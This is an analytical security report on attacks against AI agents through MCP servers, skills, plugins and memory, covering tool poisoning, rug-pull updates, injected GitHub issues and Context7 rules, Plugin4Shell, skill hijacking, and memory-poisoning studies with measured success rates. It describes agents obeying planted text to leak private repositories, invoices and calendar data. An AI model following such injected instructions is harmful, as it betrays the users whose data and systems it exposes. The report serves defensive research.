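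A developer then updates the third-party server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now includes an instruction for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each bank-details check, supposedly required for fraud detection. If a changed description does not trigger a new approval, the instruction takes effect at once. When an analyst later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends the summary. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the data to the attacker.

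This is a tool-poisoning attack that begins with a rug pull. No step breaks an access rule, because the agent uses the analyst's own permissions and sends the data to a server the company has allowed. Microsoft says the attack does not exploit a flaw in Copilot and recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to the system prompt. This is sensible because the model uses both as guidance.

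There is less evidence that this has happened to real companies. Microsoft says that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it doesn't say how many incidents there were or name any victims. The invoice case is an illustration. The guidance also promotes Microsoft's security products. That doesn't discredit the mechanism it describes, but it is a reason to want independent evidence of how common these attacks are.

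### Honest servers that pass on hostile text

A server's results can be dangerous even when its operator is honest. In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server. An attacker posted an issue, which is a public bug report, containing instructions for an AI agent to a user's public repository. The user then asked their agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the attacker's issue, followed its instructions to look in the user's private repositories, and published information from them in the public one.

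GitHub's server worked as intended when it returned the text of an issue the user had asked to see, so reviewing its code or tool descriptions would not have revealed the attack. The agent could leak data because, in the same session, it could read private repositories and public issues and also publish. This is one of the combinations of tools that can let an attacker steal data through ordinary permissions.

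The ContextCrush flaw affected Context7, an MCP server from Upstash that gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reported that Context7 had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads. Context7 let library maintainers add "Custom Rules", instructions meant for AI assistants. Researchers at Noma Security found that nobody checked or filtered these rules.

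SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants* explains that an attacker could register a fake library with Context7, add malicious rules and wait for a developer's agent to request the library's documentation. Context7 would then deliver the rules to the agent. According to VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, an attacker could use this to steal credentials and delete files on the developer's machine.

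The server looked safe by conventional standards. MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026) notes that it had only two tools, one to identify a library and one to fetch documentation, and that neither could change anything. The agent did the damage with its other tools. Approving a server because its tools are read-only therefore limits what the server can do directly, but not what the agent may do after reading its results.

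The two cases call for different remedies. A model that treated the GitHub issue only as data would be safe, but this would not work for Context7's rules, which, like a skill's instructions, were meant to be followed. Upstash could and should have checked who wrote the rules and what they contained. According to PointGuard AI's *ContextCrush Flaw Turns AI Documentation Into Malicious Instructions*, Upstash later added filtering, and no attacks using the flaw had been confirmed when Noma disclosed it.

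The severity of ContextCrush is disputed. Infosecurity Magazine called it critical, whereas VulnCheck gave it a medium score of 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck's assessment records no harm to Context7 itself and serious harm to the systems connected to it, which is accurate because Context7 is a legitimate server that passes on hostile text. The formal vulnerability record, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026), appeared only on 18 August, five months after MCPProxy's article, so a company that relied on such records alone would have learned of the problem months late.

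### Tokens and the confused deputy

Other weaknesses in MCP systems are older than language models. *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), a white paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, separates traditional threats that AI and MCP make worse from new ones. It reports that data has already leaked from systems that use MCP. Many of the traditional threats involve authorisation, the process by which a user lets a client act on their behalf.

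The Agentic AI Foundation explains the authorisation process with the example of a desktop assistant (the client) that needs documents from an online file store (the MCP server). A separate authorisation server asks the user for permission and issues a token, a piece of data that proves what access the user has granted. The assistant sends the token with each request, and the file store must check that the token is valid, was issued for the file store and covers the requested action.

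The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this process optional. A local server that uses stdio should instead take its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings and stored secrets available to the program. The server then has whatever access those credentials grant, and the user may never see a screen that lists that access.

Access tokens often allow more than the task requires. Anyone who steals a token for every file and database can use all of them, whatever the agent's task was. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and requesting more when an action needs them. But if a server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the client requests every permission the server lists. The guide defends this on the grounds that a general-purpose client cannot judge which permissions matter,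 so the user and the authorisation server should decide. This relies heavily on users, who are also unlikely to know which permissions matter.

The confused deputy problem can also arise without a language model. For example, an MCP server might connect many clients to an online calendar whose provider recognizes them all by the server's single identity.

1. A user approves the connection once, and the calendar provider stores a cookie in the user's browser as a record of that approval.

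2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the user a link that starts another authorisation request.

3. The user clicks the link. The calendar provider finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, because it cannot tell the attacker's client from the approved one.

4. The MCP server sends a temporary authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the calendar as that user.

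The guide requires such a server to ask the user for consent separately for each client. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from accepting a token issued for another service, or from passing the client's token on to a service behind it. Otherwise, an attacker who obtained a token from one service might use it at several others.

### What the 2026 revision changed

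Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to name the server they want a token for, which ties the token to that server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). WorkOS says developers still often leave this out, and many servers don't check whether a token was meant for them. The July 2026 revision adds further protections, which depend just as much on developers following them.

| Change in July 2026 | Problem it addresses | What remains |
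|---|---|---|
| Clients must check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response names it | A malicious authorisation server can trick a client into sending it a code from an honest one | Authorisation servers should include the name but do not yet have to |
| Clients must not reuse their own registration credentials with another authorisation server | Credentials from one provider can reach another | Clients have to store them separately |
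| Client registration moves towards a description published at a web address | An authorisation server has little evidence of who runs a client | The address cannot prove which program on a user's computer is asking |
| The protocol no longer keeps sessions | Large services found sessions hard to run | Servers that need to remember earlier calls must protect their own identifiers |

The revision removed sessions mainly to improve reliability and scalability. A server can now give the model an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, and the model includes it in later calls. If the server accepts that identifier without checking who sent it, an attacker who guesses or steals it can change another user's basket. The revised guide therefore forbids servers from treating an identifier as proof of identity. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*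 argues that the revision moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, which is a fair criticism at least for these identifiers.

The security guide has also grown. In May 2026 it covered five threats, including the confused deputy, session hijacking and the compromise of local servers, according to spinchange's *MCP Security Best Practices*, a set of personal notes. The current version adds sections on malicious sign-in addresses and on confusion between authorisation servers. It still has no section on tool poisoning, more than a year after Invariant's demonstration. Following the whole guide will therefore protect developers' tokens better, but it won't stop their agents from reading whatever a server puts in a tool description.

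### Is command execution a design flaw?

In April 2026 the security company OX Security claimed to have found a flaw at the centre of MCP. Its *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* says that the official software kits start local servers over stdio by running a configuration value directly as a command on the computer. An attacker who controls that value can run any command with the client's permissions.

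OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that OX ran commands on six live production platforms and that its research led to more than ten vulnerability records rated high or critical. According to OX, Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was intentional, declined to change the protocol and said that developers were responsible for checking the input. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected".

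The maintainers take the same general position in their guide, although they do not mention OX. They say stdio "itself is not inherently vulnerable" and hold the client responsible. A client that lets users add a local server with one click must first show the exact command in full, warn that it can be dangerous and get the user's approval. The maintainers also recommend running the server in a sandbox.

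Smimite, whose company audited its own MCP server in response to OX's report, considers the finding narrower than its headline and describes it as command execution through untrusted settings for starting a server. That description of the mechanism seems right. A client that starts local programs has to run commands, and a developer who writes a command in their own settings file has not given anyone new access. The danger comes when someone else can write the setting, for example through a web form on a shared platform or a configuration file in a downloaded repository. The TrustFall attack on coding agents relied on such a file.

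OX's figures also measure different things. Not every download results in a vulnerable installation, and one computer may account for many downloads. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, says the figure of 200,000 is an estimate of exposure. According to the post, OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers, and that number is still serious.

OX's stronger argument is that so many developers made the same mistake. flyingpenguin cites Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, whose developers tried and failed to filter the input. If separate teams keep getting a check wrong, the official kits could provide a safer default, such as accepting only approved programs, that developers would have to switch off deliberately. Even if Anthropic is right that starting a program is intended behaviour, its software kits can still make it too easy to use that behaviour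 unsafely.

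## Plugins and marketplaces: how add-ons are packaged, pinned and changed

A plugin puts skills and MCP server settings into one package, so a user decides once whether to install text, scripts and programs that may come from several people. Any of these parts can change after that. A marketplace's review therefore protects users only while the code and text on their machines match what the reviewers examined.

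### The Agent Plugins package

Before Agent Plugins 1.0, each client had its own plugin layout, so authors had to rearrange or duplicate components for each client they supported. Agent Plugins now defines one folder layout, in which only the manifest, plugin.json, is required. The last column of the table shows what can change even if nobody edits the package.

| Part | What it holds | What can change outside the package |
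|---|---|---|
| plugin.json | The plugin's identity and the version of the standard it follows | Nothing |
| skills/ | Skill folders, with their scripts and reference documents | Web pages that the instructions link to; software that the scripts download |
| mcp.json | Settings for local and remote MCP servers | Everything a remote server sends; a local server's code, if the settings ask for the newest version |
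| Client-specific folders | Extras for one client, such as hooks | Anything the hooks download |

Client-specific folders are named after reversed web domains (such as com.example.client) so that two vendors don't pick the same name. They also let a plugin do more in one client than in another, so a reviewer who tests a plugin in a client that ignores its hooks will never see them run.

The standard leaves distribution, installation and permissions to each client, which probably made it easier for competing companies to agree on a format. A client can therefore support the standard and still install updates without asking the user.

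### From the author to an automatic update

Suppose an author publishes a plugin for drafting release notes. It contains one skill and the address of a remote MCP server that looks up bug reports.

1. The author uploads the package to a repository managed with git, the version-control system that GitHub is built around. Git records each saved state of the project as a commit and identifies it by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from its contents and history.

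2. A marketplace lists the plugin. The skill marketplaces that Holzbauer and colleagues studied do this in quite different ways. ClawHub reviews skills and distributes its own copies. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions, but its command-line tool downloads them from GitHub. Skills.sh has no login for publishers at all and adds a skill when somebody downloads it with the marketplace's tool, provided that usage reporting is on.

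3. Scanners or staff examine the package as it stands that day. If the marketplace pins its plugins, it records the hash of the reviewed commit in its catalogue.

4. A user installs the plugin. The client reads the catalogue, downloads the files from the author's repository and should end up with the reviewed commit.

5. The author releases a new version, and the marketplace puts the new hash in its catalogue. The client then downloads that version in the background. Automatic updating is the default in Claude Code and Codex, according to the security company AIR, whose research Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* describes.

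6. The agent uses the plugin. It may open a web page that the skill links to, and it reads whatever the remote server returns. The marketplace has reviewed none of this text.

Some plugins are not pinned. In August, Red Hat (2026) described Claude Code plugin updates with no fixed version and no hash to check, so anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in the repository's main branch at that moment. AIR's research concerns marketplaces that do pin plugins. The two accounts can both be true if pinning depends on the marketplace, in which case users have to find out whether theirs does it.

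### Rug pulls through an update

A simple way to get harmful code past a review is to add it afterwards. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, although Postmark had not made it. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that the developer had added a line in version 1.0.16 that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address. Earlier versions worked as advertised, so a review of any of them would have found an ordinary email tool.

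Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe until they chose to update, but those whose client fetched the newest version at each start got the harmful one automatically. The emails still arrived, so neither group had a reason to look at the code.

Attackers have since used the same approach with skills. In a campaign that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, they cloned existing skills, waited for the copies to gather downloads, and then added code that steals credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

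Some marketplaces make such changes hard to avoid. Orca Security tested a prominent skill marketplace where the update command refreshed every installed skill at once. Users could not update one skill on its own, see what had changed or stay on a particular version. They could refuse all updates, but they would also miss fixes to legitimate skills. Orca doesn't name the marketplace, but the one it describes resembles skills.sh, where outside scanners check the skills and the command-line tool reports downloads to the operator.

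### Changed servers and rewritten links

A plugin can become harmful without being updated. The mcp.json file gives only the address of a remote server, so changing a tool description on that server, as in Microsoft's invoice example, does not change the package. A client that compared the installed files with the reviewed package would not detect the change.

Links in a skill create the same gap, as AIR showed with its own skill in June 2026. The skill was for building a brand's landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News, it included instructions for the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a web address that AIR owned. The address first led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. Once the skill was in wide use, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script.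 The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious line in the skill file. The file instructed the agent to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe observes that an honest author would write much the same guide for new software. Only the address was wrong, and a reader would need to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice it.

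This limits what better scanners could achieve. A scanner could follow the link, but on the day of the review it would have found Google's real documentation. It would have to recheck the page regularly, and even then the page's owner might show the scanner one version and agents another. A marketplace could instead refuse skills that take installation instructions from outside pages, but that would also exclude many honest skills. Anthropic's documentation already warns that such skills are risky because the outside content can change after review, as The Hacker News notes.

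AIR claims that its skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News advises scepticism because the figures come only from AIR, which ended its report by promoting its upcoming managed skill marketplace. AIR counted agents by the email addresses its script sent back, so outsiders can't check the total without its records. The Hacker News also doesn't report whether AIR removed repeat runs by the same user. Nobody has shown the number to be wrong, but it is best treated as unverified. The method can be assessed without it, because Hoppe could inspect the file and other researchers have independently shown that scanners miss linked content.

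Help Net Security relays a claim that the skill spread before being "pulled", but Hoppe found the file still in a public repository on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. Removing a skill from one catalogue doesn't necessarily remove its source, and it doesn't delete the copies that users have already installed.

### Repositories that change hands

Marketplaces that link to GitHub repositories depend on each repository's name staying with the right owner. If a developer renames their account, GitHub redirects old links to the new name. But someone else may then be able to register the old account name and create a repository of the same name, and the marketplace's link would lead to that person's files. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that have passed a certain download threshold, which protects popular projects but not small ones.

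Holzbauer and colleagues checked how many skills were vulnerable to this attack. They registered the abandoned account names and tested whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names, but stopped before creating any repository, so the existing redirects kept working. They found seven vulnerable repositories behind 121 skills, 77 of them listed on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. They kept the account names so that no attacker could take them, and notified the marketplaces.

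The affected skills were mostly obscure, with a median of 25 downloads, although one had 2,032. The researchers had to register each account by hand, so they tested only repositories with at least five stars, and the true number of affected skills was probably higher. They showed that attackers could have taken over these skills, not that anyone did. They recommend that marketplaces distribute their own copies, as ClawHub does, so that skills no longer depend on somebody else's account name. Marketplaces would then have to store the files and keep them up to date.

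AIR has published much larger figures under the name SkillJacking. According to Help Net Security, AIR found that 925 skills in active use "had been hijacked from their original maintainers", reaching 134,000 agents. But the article introduces this as a takeover that AIR demonstrated, so it is unclear whether criminals had seized the skills, AIR had taken them over itself, or AIR had only found that they could be taken over. The first would be evidence of a large attack, while the last would be a larger version of the finding about the 121 skills. Until someone independently checks AIR's figures, they are weak evidence of how often attackers take over skills.

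### Pinning and Plugin4Shell

Pinning is the main defence against harmful updates and changes of owner. Pinning to a version number is weak because the number is a label the publisher chooses. A commit hash is stronger because any change to the files produces a different hash, so someone who takes over the repository cannot simply put new code under the old one. A client that requires that hash should either get the reviewed files or refuse to install anything.

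In May 2026 AIR found that four widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, asked git for a plugin's pinned commit but never checked which code they had received. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that whoever controls a plugin's repository could make git deliver different code, and the client would still report a clean installation of the pinned commit. AIR told the vendors in June and published the flaw on 17 September under the name Plugin4Shell. The fix takes about one line of code, which makes the client check the commit on disk after the download and stop if it differs from the pin.

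| Client | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed the flaw | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had received AIR's report but had not shipped a fix | Unpatched on 21 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and advises users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent | Google does not plan to fix it |

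Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) listed the same two fixed versions on 6 October. Microsoft may have fixed the flaw since September, so Copilot users should check for a later release.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a victim who already has the plugin doesn't need to do anything. When the marketplace moves its pin to a new version, the client downloads that version in the background, and the attacker's code can arrive with it. This is a serious failure because it reaches people who chose a reviewed and pinned plugin from a marketplace they trusted.

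AIR's claim that everyone who installs marketplace plugins in a major coding agent is exposed is too broad. The attacker must first control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. According to Help Net Security, GitHub also blocks the method that works against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, while Bitbucket and privately run git servers allow it. GitHub hosts most of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected. If the same is true of plugins, this attack couldn't have reached most of them. Until Microsoft releases a fix, Copilot users can reduce their risk by choosing plugins hosted on GitHub.

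AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers from Plugin4Shell, so it has an interest in exaggerating the flaw. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their software after AIR's report, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

Google's advice also deserves some caution. Because Antigravity lacks the pinning system that the attack defeats, it is not vulnerable to the attack, but this doesn't show that its add-ons stay unchanged after review.

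### Stars, install counts and badges

Few users read a plugin's code before installing it. The rest rely on signs that other people have found it useful or safe, and most of these signs are easy to borrow or fake.

GitHub stars apply to a whole repository, not to each skill in it. AIR submitted its test skill to a repository that had 156 skills and around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and it then appeared under the repository's star count. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to inspect a skill file.

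Attackers can also build up stars on their own repositories. In November 2026 AIR described TrojanPony, a campaign that spread Windows malware through supposedly improved copies of popular skills. Five of its repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, a count the researchers suspect was artificially inflated, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络* (2026). The copies still worked like the originals, so users had little reason to distrust them.

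Install counts can be even less reliable. At the marketplace that Orca Security tested, anyone could raise a skill's count by sending web requests, because the marketplace neither checked who sent them nor limited how many it accepted. Orca's researchers added several thousand false installations to their own skill's count. If this marketplace was skills.sh, the same weakness affects research that relies on its statistics, including the download figures for the 121 exposed skills. Even an accurate count may be misleading. The 1.7 million installations reported for one family of skills in the Zenity campaign are a running total, so they don't show how many people installed the skills.

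A clean scan result is better evidence, but only for the files that were scanned. Orca found that the marketplace scanned a skill when it first appeared and again once it became popular. The researchers submitted a harmless skill, waited for it to pass, then added malicious instructions and inflated its popularity count. Real users installed the altered skill while the page still displayed the earlier result. The marketplace eventually flagged it, but by then the researchers' code had already run on users' machines. The code reported each machine's network address and name to prove that it had run, so the test included people who had not agreed to take part.

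Names can mislead users as well. Orca found that a new skill silently replaced any installed skill with the same name, even one from a different source. In one test, a harmless-looking skill made the agent install a second skill with usage reporting switched off. The second skill overwrote a widely used one from the marketplace's own operator. The user still saw a familiar name in the list, and the marketplace had no record of the installation. A warning before the overwrite would have barely inconvenienced honest users.

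How much a "verified" label proves depends on the check behind it. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory ask publishers to sign in through GitHub, which shows that a publisher controls an account but not that the account belongs to the person or company it appears to represent. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign called FakeGit, in which an attacker copied a known developer's profile under a name that differed by one character. More than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories appeared in public registries. Some registries reproduced the attacker's README in full, including its malicious download link, on sites that users might trust more than an unknown repository.

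Agents that search for add-ons on a user's behalf can be misled by the same signs. Island, the security company that uncovered FakeGit, asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, and both recommended the same malicious repository first. When asked for a skill to write cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but also passed on the installation steps for a malicious one. In other runs, it examined the malicious skill's repository more closely and refused to recommend it. The article gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often agents make this mistake.

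### What a signature proves

Digital signatures are stronger evidence than stars or labels, but they prove less than users may expect. Salát proposes a signature scheme for skills in *Fingerprinting AI Agent Skills*. He is threat intelligence director at Gen, a security company that runs a skill scanner called Agent Trust Hub.

The scheme begins with a fingerprint for the whole skill folder. Salát's method calculates a hash for every file, lists the hashes with the file names in a fixed order, and then hashes the list. Changing a single byte or file name changes the fingerprint. The method does not hash the ZIP file itself, because two ZIP files made from identical files a minute apart can differ in their timestamps and therefore have different hashes.

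The publisher signs this fingerprint with a private key, and a certificate connects the key to a named person or company. Before loading the skill, the client recalculates the fingerprint, checks that it matches the signed one, and checks that the certificate is valid and has not been revoked. If these checks pass, the files were signed with the publisher's key and have not changed since. The signature does not prove that the publisher is honest, that the instructions are safe or that nobody has stolen the key.

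TrojanPony's fake skills each came with a genuine update program from Notepad++, a popular text editor. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that this program had a valid signature. When it ran, it loaded a malicious library that the attackers had put in the same folder. The signature correctly identified who had made the updater, but it did not cover the library, and users could not tell from it why a skill for a coding agent needed a text editor's updater.

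Salát's scheme covers the whole folder, so adding such a library to another publisher's signed skill would break the signature. But the attackers could have assembled the folder themselves and signed it under a name of their own. The table compares how much a signature and a working pin would help in each case above.

| Case | What went wrong | Would a working pin help? | Would a signature help? |
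|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | The publisher added harmful code | Yes, until the user accepts the new version | No, because the publisher can sign that version too |
| A changed remote server | The operator changed its descriptions or results | No | No |
| AIR's test skill | The owner of a linked page rewrote it | No | No |
| An abandoned repository | A stranger could take the old name | Yes | Yes, if the client insists on the original signer |
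| TrojanPony | The copied skill was harmful from the start | No | Only if the user notices that the wrong person signed it |

Fingerprints are also useful without signatures. Salát suggests that if one marketplace identifies a malicious skill, others could recognise it by its fingerprint. This would catch exact copies, and AIR counted 413 copies of fake skills in the TrojanPony campaign, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026). But an attacker could evade a list of banned fingerprints by changing one character in the skill. A list of approved fingerprints is much harder to get around, because any change makes the skill unknown and the client can refuse it.

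That approach still depends on someone judging the skill correctly. One TrojanPony skill had passed three scans on skills.sh, and Infobae names Gen's Agent Trust Hub among the scanners that cleared it. If Gen had added that skill to a list of approved fingerprints, clients would have kept accepting the malware as long as it stayed unchanged.

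## Effects on memory, settings and answers

Uninstalling a skill or plugin deletes its files but does not undo what the agent wrote elsewhere while following them. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore consider it insufficient to only remove a malicious skill. An add-on can also do harm without stealing anything, by changing what the agent recommends or leaves out.

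### Where influence can persist

| Place | What can write to it | When it takes effect again | Does removing the add-on clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store, which holds saved facts, preferences and instructions | The model, or a separate program that summarises conversations | In later conversations, either in full or when an entry seems relevant | No |
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and MEMORY.md | The agent, a script or a newly installed software package | Usually at the start of a session | No |
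| Client settings | The agent, a script or anyone who can change the project | When the client starts or opens the project | Not if the add-on changed settings outside its own folder |
| Hooks | The same writers as for settings; a plugin can also bring its own | At a set event, such as the start of a session | Only hooks that are part of the plugin itself |

MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code by researchers at Cisco, reached several of these places at once. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* describes an ordinary sequence in which a developer copies a repository, lets the agent help and approves installing a dependency. An npm package can run code while it installs, and here the attacker's code reached Claude Code's memory and global hooks. According to Cisco, the version it tested loaded the first 200 lines of each MEMORY.md file directly into the system prompt,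 and the model treated them as written by the user.

Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes MemoryTrap as fixed. As in NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test, the attacker already had code running on the machine. Poisoning the memory let the attacker's instructions remain in the home directory even if the developer deleted the repository and the package.

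Criminals already use hooks for the same purpose. Tenable found that Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm and other package libraries, searches the developer's home directory for the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and other coding tools. It adds a hook to each file it finds, so the malware runs whenever the developer starts a coding session, regardless of the model's output. The planted file in the Downloads folder also used settings to register a server that Codex would start in later sessions.

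Check Point Research notes that Claude Code keeps some project settings in the repository so that a whole team shares them, and that anyone with permission to commit changes can edit them. A developer who removes a harmful setting only from their own copy may download it again when they next update from the shared repository.

### How a false memory is written and used

An agent can save something to long-term memory without an explicit command. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four routes into that memory. The agent may obey text that tells it to remember something, or follow a general rule in its system prompt to save useful information. The client may summarize a long conversation and keep the summary. Some agents, such as Hermes from Nous Research, also turn a completed task into a new skill.

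Only the first route requires text that looks like an instruction. A false statement presented as background information may satisfy a vague rule about saving useful facts, and a claim repeated across several documents may end up in the summary because repetition makes it seem important. In the last route, a harmful step becomes part of a procedure the agent wrote itself. Hermes can revise its skills after using them, and it treats steps that ran without errors as validated, so the harmful step may become more established with each use.

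Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, built a test that shows the whole path of a false memory.

1. A user gives the agent a document and asks a question about it. The attacker has hidden a rule in the middle, worded as though the user were asking for it.

2. The agent answers the question correctly. It also saves the rule to memory as one of the user's preferences.

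3. The session ends, and the document leaves the context window.

4. In a new session, the user asks the agent to create a calendar event. The agent retrieves the rule along with the user's real preferences.

5. The agent creates the event and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which gives the attacker its details.

The second conversation contains no hostile documents or messages, so a filter that checks only new ones would miss the hostile text already in memory. The same text could enter memory from a skill or from the result of an MCP tool call.

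### What controlled studies have found

Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's memory in 2024, and Dash and colleagues list his 2025 work on Gemini among real-world incidents. Early academic attacks often gave the attacker unusual advantages. In MINJA, a 2025 paper by Dong and colleagues, the attacker poisons the memory by sending prompts directly to the agent. Huang and colleagues consider this direct access a stronger assumption than the ability to plant a document. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack, Zombie Agents, because the agent had to save the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removed duplicates would have stopped the attack.

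In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker controlled only a document. They used one reusable attack template on six models from 2026, with 700 pairings of documents and false memories. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs, compared with 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For false memories meant to change the agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a client set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

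The researchers then tested 400 of the false memories in new conversations, half on a related topic and half on an unrelated one. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges cover the six models.

| Type of memory and later request | Memory retrieved | Memory used, once retrieved | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or belief, related | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41.0–73.9% |
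| Preference or belief, unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1.0% |
| Agent action, related | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Agent action, unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5.0% |

The 60–89% figure highlighted in the paper's abstract applies only after the agent has saved the memory and retrieved it for a related request. A false memory about exporting files will therefore seldom affect a conversation about holidays, but it may well affect the next export. In some products, a false memory doesn't have to be retrieved first. According to the paper, ChatGPT puts all saved memories into the context window.

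Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, so the results show that the products were vulnerable, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

Huang and colleagues tested two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so their results are weak evidence about Claude Code with Anthropic's own models. On average, the agents saved the hidden rule in 66.9% of trials with Claude Code and 73.7% with OpenClaw. In later sessions, the stored rule caused a leak in 81.7% of trials with Claude Code and 55.5% with OpenClaw. The later requests always matched the rule, which favours the attacker.

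One of their combinations, Claude Code with Qwen3-Max, leaked data in only 6.4% of trials while it was reading the hostile document, but in 70.0% of the later trials. A test that stopped after the first conversation would have made it look fairly safe, so security tests need to cover more than one session.

Most of these tests begin with little in memory, unlike an assistant that somebody has used for months. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *MemoryDojo*. They added hostile text to a single tool result, then let an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna continue with ordinary tasks on five memory systems. When memory started empty and the tasks were of the same kind, the attacker's goal came up at least once later in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs. Tuning the text for each memory system raised the range to 30.1% to 71.0%.

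They then filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before running a mixture of tasks. The attack on the memory system Letta stopped working altogether. On Memora, another of the five, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45.2% of runs, though in only 5.3% of the later tasks. A crowded memory makes the agent less likely to use a poisoned entry in any given task, but an attacker who wants a single invoice or password may need to succeed only once.

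Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the design of the memory system. Another of the five, Graphiti, saved the untuned text in nearly every run but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. It answers queries with short facts extracted from past conversations, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, these facts left out the hostile text. Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 50% across OpenClaw and Hermes, and they find that agents that save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the same readiness makes memory useful.

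Warnings in the system prompt help in some cases. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an optimised warning cut the share of false preferences and beliefs that Kimi-K2.6 saved to memory from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 64.6%. Huang and colleagues found that a similar defence often kept the rule out of memory but gave little protection once the rule was there.

### Steering recommendations and tool choice

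An attacker can influence an assistant's answers without the user's files or passwords. In February, Microsoft (2026) described companies that put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

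Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links from email traffic. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Website owners can add such buttons with ready-made tools, including an npm package. Vendors advertise these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't say how many assistants saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked in Copilot. The companies used links rather than add-ons, but a skill or MCP server could supply the same instruction with less need to persuade the user to click.

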